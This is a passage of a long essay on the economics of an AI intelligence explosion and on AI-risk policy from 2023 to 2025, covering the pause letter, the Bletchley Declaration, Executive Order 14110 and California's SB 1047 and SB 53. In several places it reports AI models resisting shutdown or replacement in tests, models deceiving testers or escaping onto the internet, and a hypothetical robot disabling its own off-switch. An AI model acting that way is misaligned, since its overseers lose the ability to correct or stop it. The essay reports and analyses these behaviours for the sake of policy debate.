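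This may not rule out an intelligence explosion, because chips also improved enormously over the same period. According to Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, chip density has doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, to about 32 million times its starting level, so it is unsurprising that the next doubling takes many more people than the first did.

Suppose the growth rate equals the number of researchers divided by A^β, where A is chip density and β (beta), which equals 1 − φ, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At 6.8% a year, the number of researchers takes a little over 40 years to rise 18-fold. In that time chip density doubles about 21 times, a rise of about two millionfold. Growth stayed steady, so A^β must also have risen 18-fold. This implies a β of about 0.2 and a φ of about 0.8, so each doubling makes the next one only 15% harder.

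If AI did the research, and its effort doubled with every doubling of chip density, each doubling would take 57% as long as the one before, because twice the effort would go into a problem only 15% harder. In this case φ = 2 − β = 1.8. On these assumptions, the best-known evidence that ideas are getting harder to find is compatible with an explosion.

The same calculation gives the opposite answer for the economy as a whole. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) takes from this research an estimate that doubling research effort eventually raises total factor productivity by about 25%, which corresponds to a β of about 3.1. Each doubling of productivity then makes the next almost nine times as hard, so doubling the effort is far from enough to offset the added difficulty, and φ is about −1.1.

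Both calculations assume that doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, which is generous because researchers may duplicate one another's work. The chip figure also leaves out the factories and experiments that chip research needs. Neither value of β describes AI research, for which economists tried to measure β directly in 2025 and 2026.

### Two models of explosive growth

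Erdil and Besiroglu, who worked at the research group Epoch AI, nevertheless consider explosive growth quite possible. They define it as world output exceeding its previous peak by more than 30% in some year. A β of 3.1 does not rule this out, because a growing economy can invest in machines as well as research.

In their model, output equals A × K^b, where K is capital and b is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. Suppose output doubles and people invest the same fraction as before in research and in machines. The extra research eventually multiplies output by 2^0.32, or 1.25, and the extra machines multiply it by 2^b. Growth accelerates if the two together more than double output, which requires

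0.32 + b > 1.

In today's economy b is about 0.3, because a second factory adds little without a second workforce. But if AI could do people's work, investors could copy the factory and its workforce together. Output would then double, so b would be close to 1 and the condition would easily hold. After reviewing such models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) similarly conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even without automated research.

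Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument is that adding AI workers and equipment could produce explosive growth, even without new ideas. They take an estimate that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second and calculate that hardware with the same capacity costs about $15,000. If an AI on that hardware could do an average American worker's job, an economy that invested about a fifth of its output would grow by more than 30% a year.

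This result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing speed. Nordhaus used 10^18 operations a second, a thousand times as many. At the same hardware prices, his figure would raise the cost to $15 million per worker, and the argument would fail until hardware became far cheaper. Erdil and Besiroglu also assume that AI software would use its hardware as efficiently as the brain does.

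Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, the difficulty of aligning AI with human aims, slow automation, and a preference for goods and services provided by people. They take regulation most seriously but think it would have to be global and lasting to prevent explosive growth, which would be hard to achieve as the cost of training AI falls. They fault many of the other objections for not saying how much growth the bottlenecks would allow. That complaint is fair, but an unmeasured bottleneck could still limit growth severely. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but warn against confidence in that estimate because it applies growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

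In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2023) examines how quickly the change might come. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers change the model's assumptions. In the model, AI becomes steadily more capable as algorithms improve and as training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it, increases. More capable AI takes over more tasks, including research on chips and algorithms, and attracts more investment, so compute grows and algorithms improve even faster.

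The length of a takeoff then depends on the gap between partial and full automation and on how fast developers cross it. In an invented example, if full automation needs a thousand times as much effective compute as partial automation, and effective compute rises tenfold a year, the takeoff lasts three years. According to *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, Davidson forecast that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

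Bostrom would have called this a moderate takeoff. There is no sudden jump, but a legislature could easily take the whole period to pass one law. Nordhaus's method would give little warning of it, because the change from 20% to 100% would look nothing like the trend of earlier decades. Davidson's forecast depends heavily on the assumption that ability rises smoothly with compute. If one missing insight were holding AI back, as Bostrom thought possible, progress could be slower before that insight and much faster after it.

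### Acemoglu's small number

In 2024, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu asked a narrower question, which was how much AI would add to productivity over the next ten years. The published version of his paper, *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), relies on Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, the productivity gain for the whole economy equals the share of the economy that a technology affects multiplied by the average cost saving there.

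*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical review, traces the share to two studies. One estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and the other implied that using it would pay in 23% of those, which makes 4.6% of the total. Acemoglu explains the saving in a short article, *Don’t Believe the AI Hype*. Experiments with ChatGPT on writing tasks and with an AI assistant in customer service suggested that the tools cut labor costs by an average of 27%, or total costs by 14.4%. So

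0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066.

That is a gain of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. According to MIT Sloan, extra investment would bring the total rise in output to about 1%. Goldman Sachs had forecast 7% for the world.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put their own reading of the evidence into Acemoglu's formula and got about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his estimate. They got 0.8 to 1.3 points by comparing AI with earlier technological revolutions. The OECD's *Miracle or Myth?* estimates 0.25 to 0.6 points, between Acemoglu's figure and theirs. Estimates can easily differ this much because Acemoglu's formula multiplies three inputs, so doubling all of them makes the result eight times as large.

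Even 1.3 extra points would only raise growth from 2% a year to 3.3%, which is far from an explosion. But none of these estimates tests the claim that future AI could cause one. Acemoglu's inputs describe what the tools of the early 2020s could do, while the explosive models are about machines that can do nearly everything, including research. If AI could do every task at the same 14.4% saving, his formula would give a one-time gain of 14.4%. The formula has no term for AI that speeds up invention or produces more AI workers, so *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that it leaves out the most important channels. His estimate is a much better answer to people who expected the chatbots of 2024 to transform the economy within a few years.

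### Thorstad's burden of proof

The philosopher Thorstad (2024) uses the evidence on research productivity to question the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself far beyond human intelligence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he argues that this idea rests on "undersupported growth assumptions." He thinks a long period of exponential or faster growth is an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence. *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis* points to drug and agricultural research, where returns to spending have instead fallen rapidly. He argues that even a small decline in research productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

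But research effort compounds too. In the chip example, each doubling made the next one 15% harder but also doubled the research effort, so progress sped up. Evidence that research productivity is falling is therefore not enough to settle the question without a measure of how fast AI's own contribution grows.

Diminishing returns are one of Thorstad's five reasons for doubt. He does not treat them as decisive, but he asks what argument is strong enough to overcome them. A defender can point to Erdil and Besiroglu's models, which predict explosive growth despite steeply diminishing returns. But these models assume AI that can replace people in most or all tasks, and Thorstad can reasonably ask for evidence that such AI is coming and that no weak link will remain.

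*Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to Thorstad and other philosophical critics, defends the more modest hypothesis that technology will progress rapidly for a period once AI can contribute to AI research. This could be true even if φ is far below 1. With the economy-wide β of 3.1, a single tenfold increase in research effort would make progress ten times as fast at first, and the pace would return to its old level only after technology had roughly doubled.

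## 2023: warning letters, the Bletchley summit and a split among investors

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Eleven months later, at the Bletchley summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a text that warned of "catastrophic" harm from AI. The argument had hardly changed since Bostrom's book. But officials who had treated general AI as a distant prospect in 2016 could now talk to a chatbot on their phones, and some of the scientists who had built the technology began to say publicly that they feared it.

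### A pause and a shutdown

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute followed its mild open letter of 2015 with a much sharper one, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. It asked first about propaganda and jobs, and then whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization." The letter eventually had 31,810 signatories.

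No leading laboratory announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. Musk signed the letter after incorporating a new AI company, xAI, earlier the same month. The signatories also asked governments to track large concentrations of computing power and promote watermarks for AI-generated content, and President Biden ordered work on both that autumn. Many other people had proposed the same measures, so little of this can be credited to the letter.

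Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought the letter asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, which Time published on March 29, he wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions, he expected everyone on Earth to die. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs. Governments would cap the computing power anyone could use and lower the cap as algorithms improved. He wrote that they should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He later explained that he meant states should enforce the ban even against a country that threatened nuclear retaliation, not that they should launch nuclear strikes themselves.

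Readers on a forum for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, argued about whether the article would alienate people. One reported that it had already come up at a White House press briefing. Another wrote that the plan made sense for someone who thought catastrophe more than 99% likely, but was "absolutely insane" for someone who thought it less than 20% likely. But even a one-in-five chance of everyone dying would justify extreme measures if they worked. Whether the plan makes sense depends at least as much on how far a ban would reduce the danger and how much it would raise the risk of war.

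### Hinton, Altman and a single sentence

On May 1 the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He had thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer did. Hinton had little to gain by saying this, so his change of mind is better evidence of real concern among researchers than a list of signatures. But he had mainly revised his view of when such machines would arrive, which is little evidence of how fast a takeoff would be.

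Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee on May 16. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out the warning about extinction from Altman's 2015 blog post and suggested that Altman might have had the effect on jobs in mind. Altman answered about jobs. He also proposed an agency that would license the most capable models, and safety tests that would check, for example, whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet.

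Two weeks later the heads of the leading laboratories signed a one-sentence statement calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Hinton, Bengio and Russell, but nobody from Meta's leadership. The statement does not specify how AI might cause extinction, so someone who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could sign it as readily as someone who feared losing control of AI itself. The signatures therefore show that many experts took extinction seriously, but not which of Bostrom's claims they accepted.

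Heads of government had begun to talk about superintelligent AI. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, O'Shaughnessy (2023) noted that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had referred to the threat of "superintelligent" AI after meeting company chiefs. President Biden had described an Oval Office discussion of whether AI could "overtake human thinking and planning." The subject had also reached the UN Security Council.

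### A threshold and a declaration

Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on AI on October 30. Most of the order deals with subjects such as fraud, discrimination and workers' rights, but it also defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight" by deception.

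Developers of such models had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and what their safety tests found, including any tests for self-replication. Until the Commerce Department worked out a better definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second also had to report it. At its theoretical maximum speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in just under 12 days, and at 40% of that speed it would need about a month.

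Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. The order's threshold was therefore about five times higher than the limit proposed in the pause letter. Companies that exceeded the order's threshold had to file reports but did not need permission.

A compute threshold is useful to anyone worried about a fast takeoff because a developer knows how much compute a model will use before training starts, when nobody has yet seen what the model can do. But the threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves each year, then after two years a developer could match a 10^26-operation model with a quarter of the operations and report nothing. Yudkowsky's falling cap was meant to address this. The order instead required the Commerce Department to update the definition regularly. President Trump rescinded the order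 on January 20, 2025, although the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some tasks in a June 2026 order resemble it.

On November 1 and 2, 2023, Sunak hosted governments, companies and researchers at Bletchley Park, where Turing and other British codebreakers had worked during the Second World War. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) calls the meeting the first of its kind. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the participating countries and the European Union warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and of possible catastrophic harm, "either deliberate or unintentional." They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop their own national policies and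 meet again in 2024, but they set no limits on anyone. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute that week, and several companies voluntarily agreed to let governments test new models.

| Text | Speed | Goals and resistance | Loss of control | Request or duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | A race between laboratories | Nothing | "Loss of control of our civilization" | Six-month pause |
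| Yudkowsky in Time | AI that thinks millions of times faster than people | An indifferent AI that uses people as raw material | No second chance | Indefinite worldwide halt |
| Altman's Senate proposals | Nothing | Models that copy themselves and escape | Implied | Licenses for the most capable models |
| Extinction statement | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | A "global priority" |
| Executive order | Rapid progress, as a reason for America to lead | Deception and self-replication | Evasion of human control | Reports to the government |
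| Bletchley Declaration | "Rapid and uncertain rate of change" | Alignment with human intent | "Issues of control" | Research and national policies |

None of the five texts describes recursive self-improvement, the basis of Good's explosion. Governments adopted the concern about losing control of AI but not the idea of an explosion. The economists' objections therefore have less force against the 2023 policies, because weak links and diminishing returns are reasons to doubt an explosion but not to doubt that a model might deceive its testers. The remedies also reflect this omission, since an agreement to meet again the following year suits only a slow takeoff. Biden's order mentioned the speed of AI progress only as something that "compels the United States to lead," which suggests more concern about rivals than about AI itself.

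### Hogarth and Andreessen

Ian Hogarth, a British investor with stakes in more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic, published an essay in the Financial Times on April 13 that called for slowing "the race to God-like AI." He used the term for a superintelligent system that learns and develops on its own and can transform the world around it. He wrote that the laboratories were running toward a finish line without understanding what lay beyond it, and proposed that governments move the most dangerous research to a closed, jointly run facility he called the Island. In June Sunak's government put him in charge of a new £100 million taskforce on AI models and said he would sell his personal holdings in companies building such models. The taskforce later became Britain's AI Safety Institute.

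The essay probably had something to do with Hogarth's appointment. But he had also co-written a well-known annual report on the AI industry since 2018, and a government looking for someone who understood AI companies might have chosen him without the essay.

Marc Andreessen, who helped write the first widely used web browser and co-founded the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), drew the opposite conclusion from the same events. In June, the firm published his essay "Why AI Will Save the World." He said he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*).

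Andreessen called the idea that AI would decide to kill people "a profound category error." He argued that AI is math and code that people own and control. He said it has no goals because it isn't alive, and that it won't come to life any more than a toaster will. This argument is weaker than LeCun's, which addressed the objectives and safeguards that engineers would choose. Russell's coffee robot isn't alive, but it has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. Andreessen also assumes that people will keep control of AI, which is the point in dispute. He wrote elsewhere in the essay that AI would probably become "the control layer for everything in the world," which would make any faults in its behavior important.

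Investors publicly disagreed with Andreessen. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply on the blog of Point Nine, another venture firm, complained that he had offered one sentence on the issue itself and otherwise psychoanalyzed the people who raised it.

Andreessen also asked what testable hypothesis the pessimists had, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. In 2023 they had few good answers. Bostrom's idea of a treacherous turn even implies that a dangerous system may look safe. Some of the argument has since become testable. Palisade and Anthropic tested whether models would interfere with their own shutdown or replacement, and found that several did. Nobody has a comparable test for the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone. Andreessen's claim that AI lacks goals because it is not alive is no easier to test, since no experiment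 on AI's behavior could prove it wrong.

Much of the essay is about motives. Economists describe some reform movements as alliances of "Baptists," who sincerely want a ban, and "bootleggers," who profit from it. Andreessen placed people with salaries in AI safety among the bootleggers. By that standard he is one too, since TIME reported that his firm had backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023. He also called the movement an apocalypse cult, like many earlier groups that expected the world to be destroyed and renewed. The comparison may help explain why some members of the Berkeley circle are so certain, but it does not explain why Hinton, who was outside that circle, came to the same fear late.

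His advice to watch what the builders do instead of what they say is better. The heads of three laboratories signed a warning about extinction and kept building AI. The reason may not be hypocrisy. The OpenAI emails suggest that the founders thought someone would build it whatever they did, though that belief is convenient for anyone who wants to build it.

Andreessen went further in October. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) listed "existential risk" as one of the names for a campaign of demoralization that he said had lasted six decades. Yet he also expected an "intelligence takeoff" and wanted to put intelligence and energy in a feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity." He accepted something close to the claim of a fast takeoff but rejected the rest of the argument. Axios, in *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023), criticized him for ignoring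 or belittling evidence that technologies had done social and economic harm.

The manifesto's harshest claim is that slowing AI causes deaths and that letting people die for lack of it is "a form of murder." About 60 million people die each year. If AI would save 10 million of them annually, a pause that delayed this by six months would mean 5 million more deaths. With 8 billion people alive, the pause would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.06 percentage points, or about one in 1,600. A six-month pause might not achieve even that, particularly if less careful rivals used it to catch up. But Andreessen did not argue that pauses are ineffective. His accusation holds only if the risk is practically zero, and he relied on the category-error argument to show that it is.

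### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The first work cited in the pause letter is a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, all four of whom objected to the letter within days. They wrote that the harms of AI come from what people and companies are doing now, such as exploiting workers, taking data and concentrating power, and that fantasies of utopia or apocalypse distract from those responsible. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later argued that the fear of superintelligence and the ambition to build it come from the same set of ideologies, and that warnings about superintelligence therefore help to sell AI.

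In June the editors of Nature told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI posed risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, defends the risk-management rule that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. The rule counters the objection that the danger is speculative, but not the complaint that talk of doomsday draws attention from present risks, since a government could accept the rule and still have too few staff to work on both present and future risks.

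O'Shaughnessy made that complaint by asking how talk of superintelligence was affecting actual policy. He pointed to the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made at the White House in July, which covered only models more powerful than any then in use. At the Senate hearing, Altman had said that his licensing scheme was "not for what these models are capable of today," and had largely avoided questions about privacy and copyright. O'Shaughnessy also worried that treating AI as a security matter would move decisions into closed forums such as the National Security Council, where civil rights groups are not represented.

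His examples show companies steering discussion toward future products, which suited them. Biden's executive order is evidence on the other side, because it covered discrimination, workers and privacy as well as evasion of human control. Vice President Kamala Harris, in London for the summit, asked in a speech whether it is not "existential" for an older man to lose his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that the House of Lords later called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said that they must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe.

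Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how these narratives affect the public. They ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Participants read five headlines with opening lines about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely that was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

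The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its ability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 in the first study and by a statistically uncertain 0.12 in the third. People in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

The one contrary result came from the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of hypotheses tested, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The larger third study found a change of +0.11, indistinguishable from zero. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that there is no consistent evidence that reading about extinction distracts people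 from immediate harms.

The experiments are good evidence of how a few headlines affect ordinary readers, but much weaker evidence about ministers and their staff, who have limited time and were the people O'Shaughnessy meant. Nobody has measured how officials would have spent 2023 without the warnings.

Extinction may also be a poor subject for building a mass movement. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained mobilization, while messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern. In 2023, the extinction argument reached governments mostly through scientists, company chiefs and advisers.

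### Who paid for the advice

Some of those advisers shared a funder. Politico reported in October 2023 that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Altman had once wanted him on OpenAI's five-person governing group. Critics told Politico that the fellows were directing Congress toward remote dangers and toward licensing rules that would favor the leading laboratories.

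Horizon replied that it did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for belief in long-term risks, and that its fellows held a range of views. Outside groups have paid for scientists to work in Congress since the 1970s, because Congress has little technical staff of its own. The funding is well documented, but it does not show what the fellows advised or whether anyone listened to them.

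In December, a second Politico report described a more direct connection. The RAND Corporation, a think tank that has long worked for the Pentagon, had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity, and its staff had helped to draft the executive order, including the reporting requirements. RAND answered that its job is to supply policymakers with research and analysis. The philanthropic network very probably had some influence on the order. This does not make the reporting requirements bad policy, just as Andreessen's investments do not make his essay false.

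Critics alleged regulatory capture, meaning that established firms shape rules to their own advantage. OpenAI gave them some reason for suspicion. In September 2022 it argued, in a paper sent to European officials, that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system under the planned AI Act, and eight months later Altman asked the Senate to require licenses for future models. O'Shaughnessy warned that requiring developers to get a license before training would make it hard for small businesses and open-source projects to compete. That is a fair objection, depending on where the line for licenses falls, but Congress did not adopt Altman's proposal. The one binding duty that came out of 2023 applied to training runs above 10^26 operations. At the prices of the time, such a run would have cost on the order of $100 million, so the duty fell on the largest companies and not on their small competitors.

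## 2024 and 2025: California's SB 1047 and the laws passed after its veto

In February 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced Senate Bill 1047, which went much further than the reporting duties in Biden's executive order. It would have made developers of large models take precautions before training one, forbidden them to release one that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and let the state sue them. One of its sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organized the one-sentence statement on extinction. The bill was the first serious attempt in an American legislature to turn worries about losing control of AI into legal duties, though it never mentions extinction or superintelligence.

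### What the bill required

California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version both houses passed, covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the targeted models as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist."

The bill defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it. That clause covered loss of control without using the phrase. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person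 could reasonably find elsewhere.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown." The protocol had to state when the developer would shut the model down and how the developer's tests addressed the possibility that someone could use the model to create another powerful model in a dangerous way. The testing requirement was the closest the bill came to addressing recursive self-improvement. Companies that rented out large computing clusters also needed a way to switch off a customer's machines. A system like Russell's coffee robot would try to disable both means of shutdown, and the bill left developers to design tests that would reveal such behavior.

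SB 1047 would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report any safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours. An incident could be the escape of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a model doing something no user had asked for, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

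The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation injured someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, rising to 30% for later violations. Courts could also award damages or order the developer to stop the violation.

### How amendments narrowed it

As introduced, the bill also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This test would still have applied if better algorithms let developers reach that performance with fewer operations. Legislators replaced it with the $100 million condition, which could exclude equally capable models as computing prices fell. If prices halved every two years, a training run that cost $100 million in 2024 would cost $50 million in 2026 and fall outside the bill. A state agency could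 change the number of operations from 2027, but it could not lower the $100 million threshold.

The April version of SB 1047 would have created a Frontier Model Division to oversee developers. In August, California legislators replaced the division with a nine-member board that would approve regulations. They also removed the penalty of perjury for false statements to the state and limited fines to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care," the standard that ordinary negligence law already applied to them, rather than give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe.

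Anthropic had asked for several of these changes. In July it said it would support the bill only if it was amended, because it objected to fines before any harm had occurred and to a new agency with broad powers. In August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs," but added that Anthropic was not certain.

Liability after the fact deters a company only up to the value of what it owns. If a company worth $20 billion causes $200 billion of damage, it can pay for only a tenth of it. Liability cannot deter a mistake that nobody survives, the case that most worried Bostrom. The parts of the bill that addressed his argument were therefore the duties before training, the ban on dangerous releases and the courts' power to order a halt, all of which survived the amendments.

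### Supporters and opponents

The bill passed the state Senate in May by 32 votes to 1, but opposition grew over the summer. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener compared the fight between AI safety experts and venture capitalists to the one between the Jets and the Sharks in West Side Story.

Hinton, Bengio and Russell, with the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, wrote to legislators in August that the bill was the bare minimum for effective regulation. They pointed out that it mostly required large companies to do what they had already promised, such as test their models for dangerous abilities. Musk called the question a "tough call" but said California should probably pass the bill. Its requirements would have applied to his own company, xAI, as well as to OpenAI, because xAI was planning models large enough to be covered.

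Ng objected that the bill regulated a technology instead of its uses. An electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, he argued, and nobody would make the manufacturer guarantee that the motor could never do harm. The analogy works well for misuse, where a person chooses what to do with the product, but less well for loss of control, because a motor does not choose its own uses. LeCun, then at Meta, blamed the bill on what he called an illusion of existential risk spread by "delusional think-tanks."

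Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who led the creation of the ImageNet image collection, warned in Fortune that the bill would harm universities and small developers who depended on open models, whose weights anyone can download. House Science Committee Democrats made the same objection and complained that the bill focused on "hypothetical risks rather than demonstrable risks." Meta, which released its Llama models openly, objected to being held responsible for what other people did with them. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), one of Li's investors, campaigned hard against the bill and told Wiener in a letter, *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), that it would weaken America's technological lead. Supporters had financial interests too. Dan Hendrycks, the head of the Center for AI Safety, had helped found a company that could have sold safety checks to developers, and he said he would give up his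 stake.

OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that it would slow innovation and that the federal government, not the states, should regulate AI. Altman had asked Congress to require licenses 15 months earlier, so the company's preference for federal rules was consistent. But Congress had not acted, and the California bill was less demanding than a licensing requirement. The opposition of OpenAI, Meta and Google counts against the charge that the largest laboratories were seeking regulatory capture.

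### Prison, kill switches and open models

Y Combinator, Altman's former firm, organized the letter that made the most alarming claim. Geek News Central (2024) quotes it as warning that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate" misuse. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, Wiener called this "categorically false." He was right about honest mistakes, since perjury requires knowingly making a false statement. But under the version Y Combinator was attacking, a developer who lied to the state could have faced criminal charges. The final text has only civil penalties, so the claim no longer had any basis when the legislature voted.

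Opponents also said that the "kill switch" would make open models illegal, because nobody can switch off a copy on someone else's computer. The final bill defined a full shutdown as stopping a model's training and the copies "controlled by a developer," so a company that had released its weights would not have had to shut down copies on other people's computers.

The rules on liability raised a more serious problem for open models. The bill would have held developers responsible for copies that other people had cheaply modified, and a user can often strip the safeguards from an open model for very little money. Before releasing a covered model's weights, a developer would therefore have needed good reason to think it was acceptably safe even without its safeguards. The bill would not have affected any open model of the time. Meta's largest, Llama 3.1, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to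 train, less than half the threshold. The bill could have discouraged the release of larger models, but only if they were dangerous or their developers could not tell whether they were. This was a real restriction, as opponents said, but they were wrong to claim that it would have ended open AI.

Another claim was that developers would have to follow federal testing guidance that did not yet exist. *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply from the bill's supporters, denies this, and the bill's text supports them, since it required developers only to "consider" such guidance.

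### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the final bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, but wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and might well need to act without Congress.

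Newsom's main objection was that the bill chose which models to regulate by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security." He also criticized it for ignoring whether a model was used in a risky setting, and for applying strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large model.

The point about size looked stronger in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model on many tests. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of R1's underlying model cost about $5.6 million, far below the bill's $100 million threshold. But more expensive models had shown these abilities first, so a law meant to catch new dangers early has good reason to start with the most expensive models.

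Newsom's point about risky settings applies to harms such as those from biased hiring software, but not to loss of control, because a model that could copy itself or deceive its developer would be dangerous inside the laboratory, before anyone had used it. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* quotes Wiener as calling the veto a setback for oversight of "massive corporations," and reports that Newsom appointed experts, including Li, to help California develop workable rules.

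### SB 53: the developer writes the rules

That group's report, in June 2025, recommended public disclosure, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener put these into a new bill, SB 53, which the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls a "weaker sequel." Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the price condition, and it applies regardless of how people use the model. Newsom had objected to such thresholds, but he accepted one when the duties were lighter.

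SB 53, as recorded in AGORA's database entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is more explicit about the danger than SB 1047 was, listing "loss of control" among the legislature's concerns. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The incident may involve help with weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user."

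A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces these risks, and must follow it. If it doesn't, the attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation. But the developer writes the framework, and the law doesn't forbid releasing a dangerous model or require a way to shut one down. An earlier version would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law doesn't include them.

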